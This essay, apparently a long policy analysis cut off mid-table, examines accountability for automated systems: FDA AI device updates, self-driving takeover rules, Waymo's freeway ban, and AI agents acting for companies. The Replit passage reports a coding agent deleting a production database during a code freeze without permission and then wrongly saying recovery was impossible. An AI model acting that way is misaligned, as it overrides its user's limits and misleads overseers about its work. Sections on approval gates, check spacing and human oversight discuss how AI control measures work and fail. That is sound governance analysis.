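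In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices, which it stresses does not change its policy. Lenz (2026) reports in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards, such as repeated benchmark tests and clinicians' reviews of sampled outputs. Lenz thinks change control plans could help, but notes that the FDA's paper doesn't discuss how manufacturers should define the requirements behind their pass marks. A plan needs those pass marks to judge whether an update is acceptable.

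The paper keeps responsibility with the company that sells the device. A company that develops a general-purpose model could file information about it with the FDA, but Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that this would not authorise any medical use. The manufacturer of each device would still have to show independently that it is safe and effective.

Other critics worry that plans already rely too much on manufacturers. The manufacturer collects the data, runs the tests and decides whether an update has passed. It keeps the results in its own files, and the FDA does not intend to review those updates again when the manufacturer next applies. The manufacturer may also repeat a failed test if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. If an update with no real improvement has a 5% chance of passing by luck, ten attempts give it a 40% chance of passing at least once.

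This is harder to check when manufacturers use AI to evaluate their updates. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) considers language models that grade another model's answers and help choose which version to release. The FDA sets no standard for how accurate these AI judges must be, and early studies suggest that judges from different model families make some of the same mistakes. The paper proposes that manufacturers document an independent clinical evaluation of any update that an AI judge selects. Much of the evidence is preliminary, as the paper acknowledges, but the proposal is sensible even if the problem turns out to be small.

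The FDA has some protection against a careless or dishonest manufacturer. It can inspect the records, and for the highest-risk devices it must refuse a plan if the manufacturer's quality system is inadequate. The plans are also narrow, so an inspector can compare a specific change with a specific pass mark. Broader plans would weaken that check, so the FDA should require independent testing before it allows them. An outside body could hold test data that the manufacturer never sees and publish the results for each version. Until then, a manufacturer whose change is too broad for its plan can still apply to the FDA and wait a few months, whereas a hospital that doubts the manufacturer's tests would have to run its own.

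## Self-driving cars and who takes over when the system fails

When a self-driving system fails on a motorway, the car needs a replacement driver within seconds, so engineers and legislators have worked out who takes over in more detail than bank and medical-device regulators have for the systems they oversee. If a hospital's AI software fails, by comparison, a radiologist can usually still read the scan. The person who must take the wheel isn't necessarily the one who should answer for a crash or compensate the victims.

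### Levels of automation

SAE International, an engineering standards body, divides driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. The human's role changes most between levels 2 and 4.

| Level | Who drives while the system is on? | Who takes over if it fails? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The human, who must watch the road while the system steers and controls the speed | The same human, immediately and perhaps without a warning |
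| 3 | The system, in limited conditions | A human who need not watch the road but must respond to a request to take over |
| 4 | The system, in limited areas or conditions | The system, which must bring the car to a safe stop without human help |

Suppose a Level 3 car is driving itself on a motorway and approaches roadworks it can't handle. It sounds a chime and displays a request for the driver to take over. If she doesn't respond, it strengthens the warnings, for example by vibrating her seat. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping, normally requires the car to wait at least ten seconds after the request before it starts an emergency stop. At 60 mph, it travels about 270 metres in that time. It then switches on its hazard lights and slows down, often in its own lane. A stationary car in a motorway lane is dangerous, so stopping this way is much less safe than the driver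 taking over.

### How quickly people take over

Most drivers take back control from an automated car well within ten seconds when prompted. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies and found an average take-over time of about 2.7 seconds. Drivers took longer if they were holding a phone or tablet, and less time if the situation was urgent or they had already practised taking over.

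The average takeover time is a poor basis for limiting how long drivers have to take control, because slower drivers may exceed the limit. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) let 26 drivers in a simulator take over at their own pace, and the slowest needed about 26 seconds. There was no emergency, so some may not have hurried. Still, a car that allows ten seconds must be able to handle drivers who need longer.

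Drivers may drive badly just after they take over from the car. Gold and colleagues (2013) warned drivers in a simulator either five or seven seconds before they reached an obstacle. Those with less time decided faster, but their reactions were generally worse. Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers took 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. People in a simulator usually expect something to happen, so drivers on a real road may do worse after an uneventful hour.

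### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an experimental Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted a Volvo with its own driving system, which did all the driving on a mapped route. An employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat at the wheel to watch the road and intervene in an emergency.

In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last few seconds before the crash.

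| Seconds before impact | Uber's system | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Has not detected Herzberg | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects her and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "other" and "vehicle" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle outside the car's path | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
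| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path and begins a one-second pause | Still looking down |
| About 1 | Still pausing | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Starts to steer |

The system detected Herzberg early enough but couldn't predict her path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the system reclassified her, it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it kept treating her as a stationary object or as traffic in the next lane.

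Uber had added the one-second pause so that the car wouldn't brake violently for false alarms. During the pause, the system neither braked nor warned the driver. Afterwards, it would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision. By then it couldn't, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

About 19 minutes before the crash, the system warned Vasquez that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. The crash came a fifth of a second after a later warning.

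### What the investigators found

Vasquez's phone had been streaming a television programme for the whole trip. She looked down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but its data showed otherwise. According to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, her lawyers later said the programme was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she looked at Uber's messaging program on a work phone.

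The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond, which would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It concluded that Vasquez's distraction was the probable cause, and that Uber's poor safety management, Herzberg's decision to cross there, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing had contributed.

Uber had removed other protections that might have saved Herzberg. The Volvo came with automatic emergency braking, but Uber disabled it during automated driving, partly because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. The braking system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the rest.

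Until autumn 2017, Uber had also put two employees in each car. It switched to one after introducing a tablet that made events easier to record, which allowed it to run more cars. The change gave the remaining employee an extra task and left nobody beside her to notice if she stopped watching the road.

Each car had a camera facing the driver, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. They still identified 18 drivers who had broken the ban on phones between April 2017 and February 2018, so Uber had reason to suspect a wider problem. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had looked at Vasquez's recordings before the crash. Uber had no safety department, and its head of operations also served as safety manager despite having no experience in that role.

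When Uber resumed testing nine months later, it had fixed the radar conflict and removed the one-second pause. It had also restored the second employee and installed a camera that sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds. In Uber's simulation of the crash, newer software started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. The company could have taken at least some of these precautions earlier.

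### One person convicted

Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber, so it passed the case to Sheila Polk, the chief prosecutor of another Arizona county. In a short letter, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, but gave no reasons. She recommended that an expert establish what the driver would or should have seen. Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family, according to Fortune (2019).

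Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

The case looks like a clear example of Elish's moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for a failure she could do little to prevent. Uber had removed other safeguards and relied on Vasquez to monitor the automation, a task the NTSB says people do very poorly. Her lawyer argued that a crash was inevitable with only one employee in the car. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, a commentary in an Arizona law journal, asks whether it was reasonable to expect her or anyone else to respond instantly.

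But Vasquez would not have needed to respond instantly if she had been watching the road. Uber had trained its drivers to look out for jaywalkers and had banned phones. The prosecutor, Tiffany Brady, told the court that Vasquez had "one job and one job only". Automation can make anyone's attention drift, but Vasquez chose to play a television programme for the whole trip. The NTSB blurs this distinction by describing her distraction as both deliberate and a typical effect of automation.

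Vasquez had too much control over the outcome to be only a crumple zone. The criminal case covered only her failure, not Uber's, although Uber's managers had months rather than seconds to prevent the crash. She may deserve some blame and still have received more than her share. The NTSB's finding of probable cause doesn't settle how to divide the blame, because the agency investigates how to prevent accidents and does not assign legal fault.

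### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, Uber's car would not have counted as self-driving. To qualify, a car must be able to drive safely and legally without anyone monitoring it "with a view to immediate intervention". A company therefore can't meet the standard by hiring someone to catch the car's mistakes.

Every authorised car must have an authorised self-driving entity, which is listed in a public register. The entity must have a good reputation and sound finances, and it has general responsibility for ensuring that the car continues to pass the test. This makes it the responsible decision-maker for how the car drives.

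Some self-driving cars will still need a human for part of a journey. Under the Automated Vehicles Act, a person in a position to control the car while it drives itself is the user-in-charge. The user-in-charge is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives. If it runs a red light, the government can take action against the self-driving entity instead. PACTS's *Welcoming the Automated Vehicles Act* (2024) explains that the user-in-charge remains responsible for matters such as keeping the car roadworthy and resuming control when asked.

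The Act calls a request to take over a "transition demand". Ministers must set requirements designed to ensure, as far as reasonably practicable, that:

- anyone who could legally be the user-in-charge can perceive the demand, including people with disabilities;
- she has enough time to prepare and take control;
- the car continues to drive safely and legally in the meantime;
- the car alerts her again when the time runs out, and deals safely with the situation if she still hasn't taken over.

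The Act doesn't specify how many seconds a user-in-charge must have to respond to a demand to take over. That makes sense, because the time needed varies with circumstances such as a sleepy passenger or a sudden snowstorm. But a user-in-charge who ignores a demand can lose her immunity, so the immunity protects her much less if the time is too short. Ministers should therefore base the limit on drivers who are slow to respond rather than average ones.

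For journeys with no user-in-charge, the government can license an operator with general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems. The operator and the self-driving entity can be different companies. If a robotaxi breaks down in a tunnel, the operator has to deal with it, and the self-driving entity may have to explain why the car failed.

The Act also lets a minister suspend an authorisation without the company's consent, even if there has been no crash. The minister can do this if the car has committed a traffic infraction or no longer passes the test, or on suspicion while officials investigate.

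Parliament has some power to block changes to the safety standard. The government must write principles designed to ensure that self-driving cars are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and both Houses must approve the first version. Later versions take effect after 40 days unless either House objects, so a government could weaken the principles more easily than it could introduce them.

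### Paying the victims first

An injured person would normally claim from the car's insurer under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, without having to prove that the software was defective or work out which company wrote it. The insurer could then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, an analysis by the law firm CMS, notes that ministers will also be able to order regulated companies to provide redress if they break the rules and road users suffer a loss or "annoyance".

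This arrangement separates compensation from blame, so the victim should not have to wait for an insurer and a software developer to resolve a dispute that might take years. The refused loan applicant has no such protection, because nobody insures her against a bank's faulty score.

Britain hasn't yet put most of this into practice. The government can't authorise any car until the safety principles take effect, and a user-in-charge has no immunity unless the car is authorised. *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (Lightwood, 2026) announced a consultation on the draft principles in June. The consultation closed on 9 September, according to Future Transport News. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses* (2026) reports that the government expects to complete the framework by late 2027.

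Companies can already apply for permits to run automated passenger services. That part of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 took effect on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026 enter into force* (2026). Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* describes the permits as among the first significant parts of the Act to operate. The permits make taxi and bus services possible, but don't replace the authorisation that a self-driving car will need.

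### The verdict against Tesla

American courts have often had to divide responsibility after a crash. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone, bent down to look for it and drove through an intersection at about 62 mph. The car hit a parked SUV and two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

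Autopilot was a Level 2 system, so McGee was supposed to watch the road and take over if it failed. He admitted he was wrong to be distracted. Tesla argued that its technology had nothing to do with the crash. According to Fortune (2025), the plaintiffs argued that the name "Autopilot" misled drivers about what the system could do.

In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash (Claims Journal, 2026). Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* lists the amounts as $19.5 million for Benavides's estate, $23.1 million for Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. The first two are Tesla's one-third share of the compensation. McGee had settled separately, and Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million.

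In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla has appealed, and in July business groups asked the appeals court to throw the verdict out (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026). They argue that the punitive damages are excessive and that the verdict would require manufacturers to adopt safety features that aren't standard in the industry.

The dispute is partly about whether a manufacturer can make the driver the fallback and then disclaim responsibility when the driver predictably stops paying attention. Tesla's best argument is that McGee knew he was supposed to be driving. But a manufacturer can monitor drivers' attention and limit where its system works, while an individual driver has little control over the behavior the system encourages. The jury's split of responsibility reflects both arguments better than the criminal case against Vasquez did, although the verdict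 includes no reason for setting Tesla's share at 33% rather than 20% or 50%.

Britain's new law would probably not have made Tesla responsible for McGee's driving. Autopilot required constant monitoring, so McGee would have been an ordinary driver without immunity. But the Act addresses the plaintiffs' complaint about the name Autopilot. It lets ministers reserve certain marketing terms for authorised self-driving cars and bans communications likely to confuse people about what a car can do. This should make it harder for a company to sell a car as self-driving while leaving the driver responsible for the car's mistakes.

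Assigning responsibility in advance also spares victims some of the delay. The plaintiffs waited more than six years for the verdict against Tesla and were still facing an appeal more than a year later. Under the American approach, however, a jury can examine what the manufacturer knew and punish the company. An insurer's prompt payment alone does neither, so the British scheme also needs regulators willing to investigate and impose penalties.

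### Waymo as its own fallback

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs robotaxis in 15 American metropolitan areas. The cars operate at Level 4, so no passenger has to take over. If a car can't continue, it is supposed to stop safely by itself.

The car can also request help from Waymo's remote staff, which the company compared in 2024 to phoning a friend. A remote worker can look through the car's cameras, answer a question or suggest a route, but the car still does the driving and can reject the suggestion. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, says there are many "human components behind the scenes" and objects to calling the cars autonomous (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

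Remote help works best when the car detects that it needs help. A car that mistakes a closed lane for an open one would not detect that need. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident in San Francisco, another Waymo car tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. News reports don't establish whether any of these cars had contacted remote staff.

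California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that the cars kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrections. The DMV had already restricted them after similar incidents in May, and Waymo had made the corrections and gradually resumed freeway rides from late July. Waymo must show the DMV that it has fixed the problem before its cars can return to freeways.

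The DMV could act before anyone was hurt because Waymo's permit gave the agency that authority, but its order applies only in California. Brian Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo itself decided to pause freeway rides in its other markets. Passengers in Phoenix therefore depended on the company's judgment, whereas a British suspension could cover the whole country.

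Waymo's record is otherwise strong. Waymo reports that over more than 270 million driverless miles to June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer crashes that caused injuries, and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death, than comparable human drivers would have had. A separate study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, covered about 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

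The exact size of Waymo's safety advantage over human drivers is uncertain. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, points out that crash data for driverless cars are harder to analyse than data for human drivers. Reimer adds that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so some of the miles in its figures come from older versions. Still, the advantage is large enough that replacing Waymo's cars with human drivers on city streets would probably lead to more injuries.

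The case for allowing self-driving cars on freeways is weaker. Waymo began offering freeway rides in California only in November 2025 and paused them for part of 2026, so freeway rides probably account for few of the 270 million miles. Crash statistics also leave out the incidents that led to the ban, because none of them ended in a collision. A car may drive into several construction zones without hitting anyone before it hits a worker.

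Waymo is still testing on freeways, but with specialists behind the wheel. Uber also relied on a person behind the wheel to take over in Tempe, so the DMV should ask how Waymo checks that its specialists are watching the road.

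## AI agents that act for companies

Companies now let AI agents pay invoices, answer customers and change software without asking a person to approve each step, much as Waymo's cars drive without asking a passenger to approve each turn. When an AI system only gives advice, nothing happens until a person acts on it, so a loan officer, for example, has a chance to disagree. An agent's mistake takes effect immediately unless someone has arranged for the agent to wait before acting.

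### One instruction, many decisions

Suppose an airline has a backlog of 2,000 refund claims. A manager instructs an agent to clear it according to company policy, and the agent reads each claim, decides whether it qualifies, pays the customer if it does, and closes the file. The manager has made one decision in place of the 2,000 that employees would have made, and she may never see how the agent handled cases the policy doesn't mention.

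Mistakes can also build on each other. Singapore's technology regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes a supply-chain agent that makes up an inventory figure, causing later steps to order far too much or too little. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes an agent's "action-space", what its tools and permissions let it do, from its autonomy, how freely it chooses its steps. A payroll agent that follows a fixed procedure has little autonomy but could still empty a bank account. A research agent may plan all its own work, but it can't alter the company's records if it can only read them.

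### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt used Air Canada's website to book flights between Vancouver and Toronto. Its chatbot said that passengers could claim a reduced bereavement fare after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The chatbot also linked to the airline's actual policy, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt paid full fare and applied for the reduced fare within days, but the airline refused.

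In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case in British Columbia, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Air Canada never explained this argument, so the Civil Resolution Tribunal paraphrased it as a claim that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The tribunal rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website.

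The airline had authority over its fares throughout, but it lacked an effective check that the chatbot's answers matched the airline's policy. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline offered only a $200 coupon. A year later the Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees. Moffatt, who had no lawyer, had by then been out of pocket for about 15 months.

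The decision is narrower than people often assume. Air Canada lost because it had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. A company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might therefore escape liability for a rare wrong answer, leaving the customer with the loss. The ruling also came from a small-claims tribunal, which other courts don't have to follow.

### Replit's code freeze

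In July 2025 a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted a customer's production database, the live data behind an application. It acted without authorisation during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) use the case in *The Ineliminable Anchor* to argue that checks on long tasks must come before irreversible actions.

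The customer, software investor Jason Lemkin, had authority over the project and had told the agent to make no changes without his permission. But Replit controlled what the agent was technically able to do, and had not blocked its access to live data. The freeze was only an instruction that the software did not enforce, so the agent was able to make the deletion without Lemkin's approval.

Lemkin, the customer, restored the data himself from an earlier version after the agent wrongly reported that this was impossible. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised, promised a refund and said the company had begun separating development databases from live ones. The refund offer came after Lemkin had complained to a large audience online, and a less prominent customer might have received less.

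Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, argue that calling an agent "autonomous" hides the people who set its permissions, designed its training and authorised its use. This fits the Replit case well. They also write that when such systems fail, "the failure is everyone's and no one's". That is a poor description of the Replit case, because the company could have separated the databases earlier and started doing so within days of the deletion. The phrase better describes cases where an agent combines several companies' products and none of those companies could have foreseen the result.

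### Which company is responsible?

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), also holds that an agent cannot answer for its own actions. *Data protection and privacy risks*, part of its January 2026 report on agents, states that agents "are not and should not be considered as legal entities", even if organisations try to blame them for errors.

On 8 October 2026 Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). The regulator had also made enquiries about agents in developers' own tests. *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO* (Hodge, 2026) describes the statement as a strong warning that companies remain responsible for protecting personal data.

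The statement leaves open which company that is. Data protection law puts most duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. The airline in the example would probably be the controller for its refund agent, because it chose the purpose. But a company that provides the platform the agent runs on may also be a controller if it reuses the passengers' records to improve its product.

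The regulator asked companies for evidence on this question by 20 November. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, reports that the request's six themes also included security and logging, and that the answers will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. Even a clear code would cover only personal data, so a company whose agent deleted only stock records would have to rely on its contract with the supplier.

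### Singapore's framework

Singapore launched its framework for AI agents at Davos on 22 January 2026. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the government's announcement, calls it the first in the world to give companies comprehensive guidance on using agents. A revised version followed in May, after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework is guidance, so it carries no penalty for companies that ignore it.

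Under the framework, companies should limit an agent's risks before using it, make people accountable for it, build technical controls, and prepare its users. One of the framework's case studies is Dayos, a company that uses an agent to handle its own IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review it.

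| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Resolve the request once the user confirms, with regular audits of a sample |
| 30% | Accounting updates, failed connections between systems | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Live software releases, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing |

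The arrangement lets engineers focus on the requests that need their attention, but its categories overlap. Dayos treats access requests as fully reversible, yet granting one usually means changing someone's permissions, which belongs in the most restricted group. And if an employee has already read a confidential file, revoking access doesn't undo the disclosure. The case study reports savings of $121,000 a year on software licences but no error rate.

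IMDA holds organisations accountable for what the agents they use do, and recommends giving every agent a unique identity tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent. Tying it to a supervising agent is weak unless the chain eventually reaches a person, since the name of another agent is little help to a customer with a complaint.

The framework recommends human approval before high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, and suggests that the system refuse an action if the approver can't be reached. Because a small change to one agent can disrupt others, companies should also define when a change needs review.

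This advice is less useful on compensation. Companies should clarify each supplier's obligations by contract and reconsider the project if the gaps are too risky, but these steps do not establish who will pay a customer. An airline could follow most of this advice and still refuse to compensate a passenger, as Air Canada did with Moffatt.

### A register of decision rights

A policy can require human oversight without naming who will do it. In *A decision-rights register for AI agents in private capital firms*, the consultant Coney gives the example of a partner who receives an investment memo and asks whether anyone checked a figure the model produced. Coney recommends a register of which AI systems may make decisions, who reviews and approves their outputs, and how the firm documents this. The register should show whether a named person was responsible for each decision.

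For the airline's refund agent, one row might look like this invented example:

| Action | Limit | Approver | Evidence kept | Person to call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay a refund for a bereavement fare | C$500 per claim and C$20,000 a day | Priya Shah, refunds manager, for anything above either limit | The claim, the version of the policy applied, the agent's log, and the time and reason for any approval | Priya Shah, or Tom Reid at night; either can suspend the agent |

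Moffatt's C$650.88 refund would have needed the refunds manager's approval. The daily limit matters as much as the limit per claim. Without a daily limit, an agent that misread the policy could pay 1,000 claims of C$499 each without needing approval, costing the airline almost half a million dollars.

These columns leave out who may change the limits and who compensates a customer after a mistake. Without the first entry, an analyst could raise the limits as easily as the bank's analyst raised the cut-off score.

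The limits protect only the airline. If the agent wrongly refuses a claim, it pays out nothing, so it reaches no limit and no manager is involved. California's law on health insurance instead requires a professional to make any refusal on medical grounds, though software may approve care. The airline could add a second row to its register for refusals, requiring a manager to review any claim the agent would refuse.

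### Gates that block an action

An agent can exceed a limit that is only written in a register. *LERA* (Liu, 2026), a design by an independent researcher, would make it technically impossible for a system to act until someone authorises it. Liu argues that automated systems generally act unless someone interrupts them.

The design has two parts. The first judges whether an action should happen but cannot carry it out. Every action must pass through the second, a gate that stays shut until it receives a valid authorisation from the first. The design rests on two principles that Liu calls axioms. One is that a system's ability to do something never gives it permission to do it. The other is that an action must result from a judgment, not merely follow one.

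Liu compares the gate to the safety interlock on a factory machine, which keeps the machine from starting until its guard is in place. The paper also compares it to a circuit breaker, since no current flows until the breaker is closed. The interlock is the better comparison because a household breaker normally stays closed and cuts the power only when something goes wrong, which is the arrangement *LERA* is meant to replace.

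At Replit, an approval gate on the live database would have blocked the deletion unless Lemkin had approved it. A gate would have been much less suitable for Air Canada's chatbot, because an employee would have had to approve every answer.

The design is untested, and the central claim about existing systems is too broad. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company featured in Singapore's framework, already has a payroll agent that can't act outside its authorisation. Before each monthly run, the human resources director specifies which employees' records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims and the maximum total transfer. Secure hardware blocks any action outside these limits and records the attempt.

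*LERA* also covers only whether a judgment has authority, not how good it is. Cigna's doctors could have satisfied such a gate with a judgment every 1.2 seconds. The judgment may combine algorithms and rules with human input, so a company could install the gate and still let software do most of the judging.

Doing nothing is not always safe either. If an agent that detects fraud must wait for approval before freezing an account, the thief may empty the account in the meantime. Engineers of self-driving cars faced the same problem with cars that stop in a motorway lane. A company would need to decide what should happen while the agent waits for approval of each kind of action.

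### How far apart to place checks

Few companies would want an agent to stop for a check before every step of a long task. Li and colleagues offer a formula for how many steps an agent can take between checks. A step is a fixed unit of work, such as one round in which a coding agent edits a program, tests it and tries again.

Suppose each step has a probability of at least *p* of being correct if all the earlier steps were correct. The probability that *L* steps in a row are correct is then at least *p* multiplied by itself *L* times, or *p*^*L*. The company chooses a target for this probability, τ (the Greek letter tau), and looks for the largest *L* that meets it. Taking logarithms gives:

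L* = floor(ln τ / ln p)

"Floor" means rounding down to a whole number. If each step is 95% reliable and the target is 50%, the calculation is −0.693 divided by −0.0513, or about 13.5, so the company should check every 13 steps. The probability that all 13 are correct is 51.3%, and a fourteenth step would reduce it to 48.8%.

| Reliability of each step | Steps between checks, 50% target | Steps between checks, 90% target |
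|---|---|---|
| 95% | 13 | 2 |
| 99% | 68 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 692 | 105 |

A 50% target is lenient, since almost half of the 13-step stretches could contain an error when someone checks them. Raising the target to 90% means checking every two steps, which may remove much of the reason for using an agent. At 99.9% reliability, an agent could run more than 100 steps between checks and still meet the 90% target.

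The formula assumes that each stretch starts from a correct state and that *p* holds for every step, including the hard ones. Errors don't have to be independent. The company must measure *p* on its own tasks, and a step counts as correct only if it also caused no unacceptable irreversible consequences. Equally spaced checks are not enough to prevent such consequences, because an agent that checks in after step 13 could delete a database at step 3. Li and colleagues therefore add separate checks before irreversible actions.

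The formula also leaves out how good the checker is. For a task of 100 steps with eight checks, Li and colleagues assume a checker who corrects 99% of faulty stretches and never spoils a correct one. The chance that at least one check leaves an error in place is at most 3.8%. Under the same model, a checker who corrects 90% raises that ceiling to 33%, and one who corrects 40%, the share of errors that the loan officers caught in the earlier example, raises it to 94%. These are upper limits rather than predictions, but they suggest that a company should measure how reliably its reviewers correct errors before it works out the exact spacing of checks.

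Checking in the middle of a task may not be worthwhile, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that this is an open question. With the 99% checker, the ceiling on errors is about 1% for a single check at the end, compared with 3.8% for checks along the way. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 3.8% includes errors that a later check might repair. Checks along the way can also prevent wasted work and catch harm earlier.

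More checks also achieve little if the checker can read only the agent's own record. Li and colleagues prove that if a successful run and a failed run would leave identical records, nobody can reliably tell from the record alone which one happened. A reference to a paper that doesn't exist can look exactly like a real one until someone searches for it. Similarly, a supervisor at Air Canada could have read Moffatt's whole conversation without noticing the mistake, unless she knew the fare policy or looked it up.

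### What approval costs

An employee who spent three minutes on each of the airline's 2,000 refund claims would need 100 hours. If she clicked "approve" every ten seconds, she would finish in under six hours, and the airline would record 2,000 approvals in both cases. IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of every agent is impractical at scale, and warns that constant requests lead to fatigue and automation bias.

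To find people who approve by habit, IMDA suggests measuring how quickly they respond and how often they reject or change an action. Very fast responses are a good warning sign. A low rejection rate is hard to interpret, as was the radiologists' growing acceptance of the AI tool's alarms. So a better test would be to plant known errors among the real requests.

For high-risk actions, the framework also suggests asking reviewers for a written reason whether they approve or reject, so that approval is not the easier choice.

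Some companies interrupt users less often by letting one approval cover later actions. CodeBuddy, a coding agent made by the Chinese technology company Tencent, can read files without asking. Permission to edit files lasts for one session, while permission to run a command can last for a whole project. A lasting approval is a standing instruction, and a command that was harmless in a prototype could be dangerous once the project handles customers' data.

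Limits on what an agent can do have a strong advantage over approvals, because the people who give approvals get tired. IMDA generally prefers limits built into the system to instructions that the agent is supposed to follow. An agent without permission to write to a live database can't delete it, whether or not anyone is watching. Limits can also give people fewer and better decisions to make. Terminal 3's human resources director gives one authorisation a month and can compare the proposed total with the previous month's payroll. She would probably learn less from approving hundreds of individual transfers.

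But an agent can make mistakes within its limits. For example, a cap on total payroll would not reveal that two employees had received each other's salaries. Agents with sensible limits may also work against each other, for example if one offers refunds to settle complaints quickly and another blocks them to protect revenue. Some harms, such as offensive replies to customers, are hard to define in fixed rules, so IMDA accepts that another AI model may be the best safeguard against them.

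Limits also move the important decision to whoever sets them. If the airline lets its agent settle 90% of the backlog alone, an employee with ten hours could spend three minutes on each of the other 200 claims. That seems a better use of her time than glancing at all 2,000, provided the airline also re-examines a random sample of the claims she never saw, including those the agent refused.

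## Release and safety decisions at frontier AI developers

An airline can limit what its refund agent does, but the developer of the underlying model decides whether it is safe enough to release. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which build some of the most capable ("frontier") models, make these decisions under safety policies they wrote themselves. A policy typically sets capability thresholds, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, and specifies the safeguards a model needs once it crosses one. Anthropic published the first such policy in 2023, and 11 other companies have followed, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis.

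### Who approves a release

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, both give the final decision to the chief executive, but they give the board different roles.

| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy | The chief executive or someone the chief executive designates |
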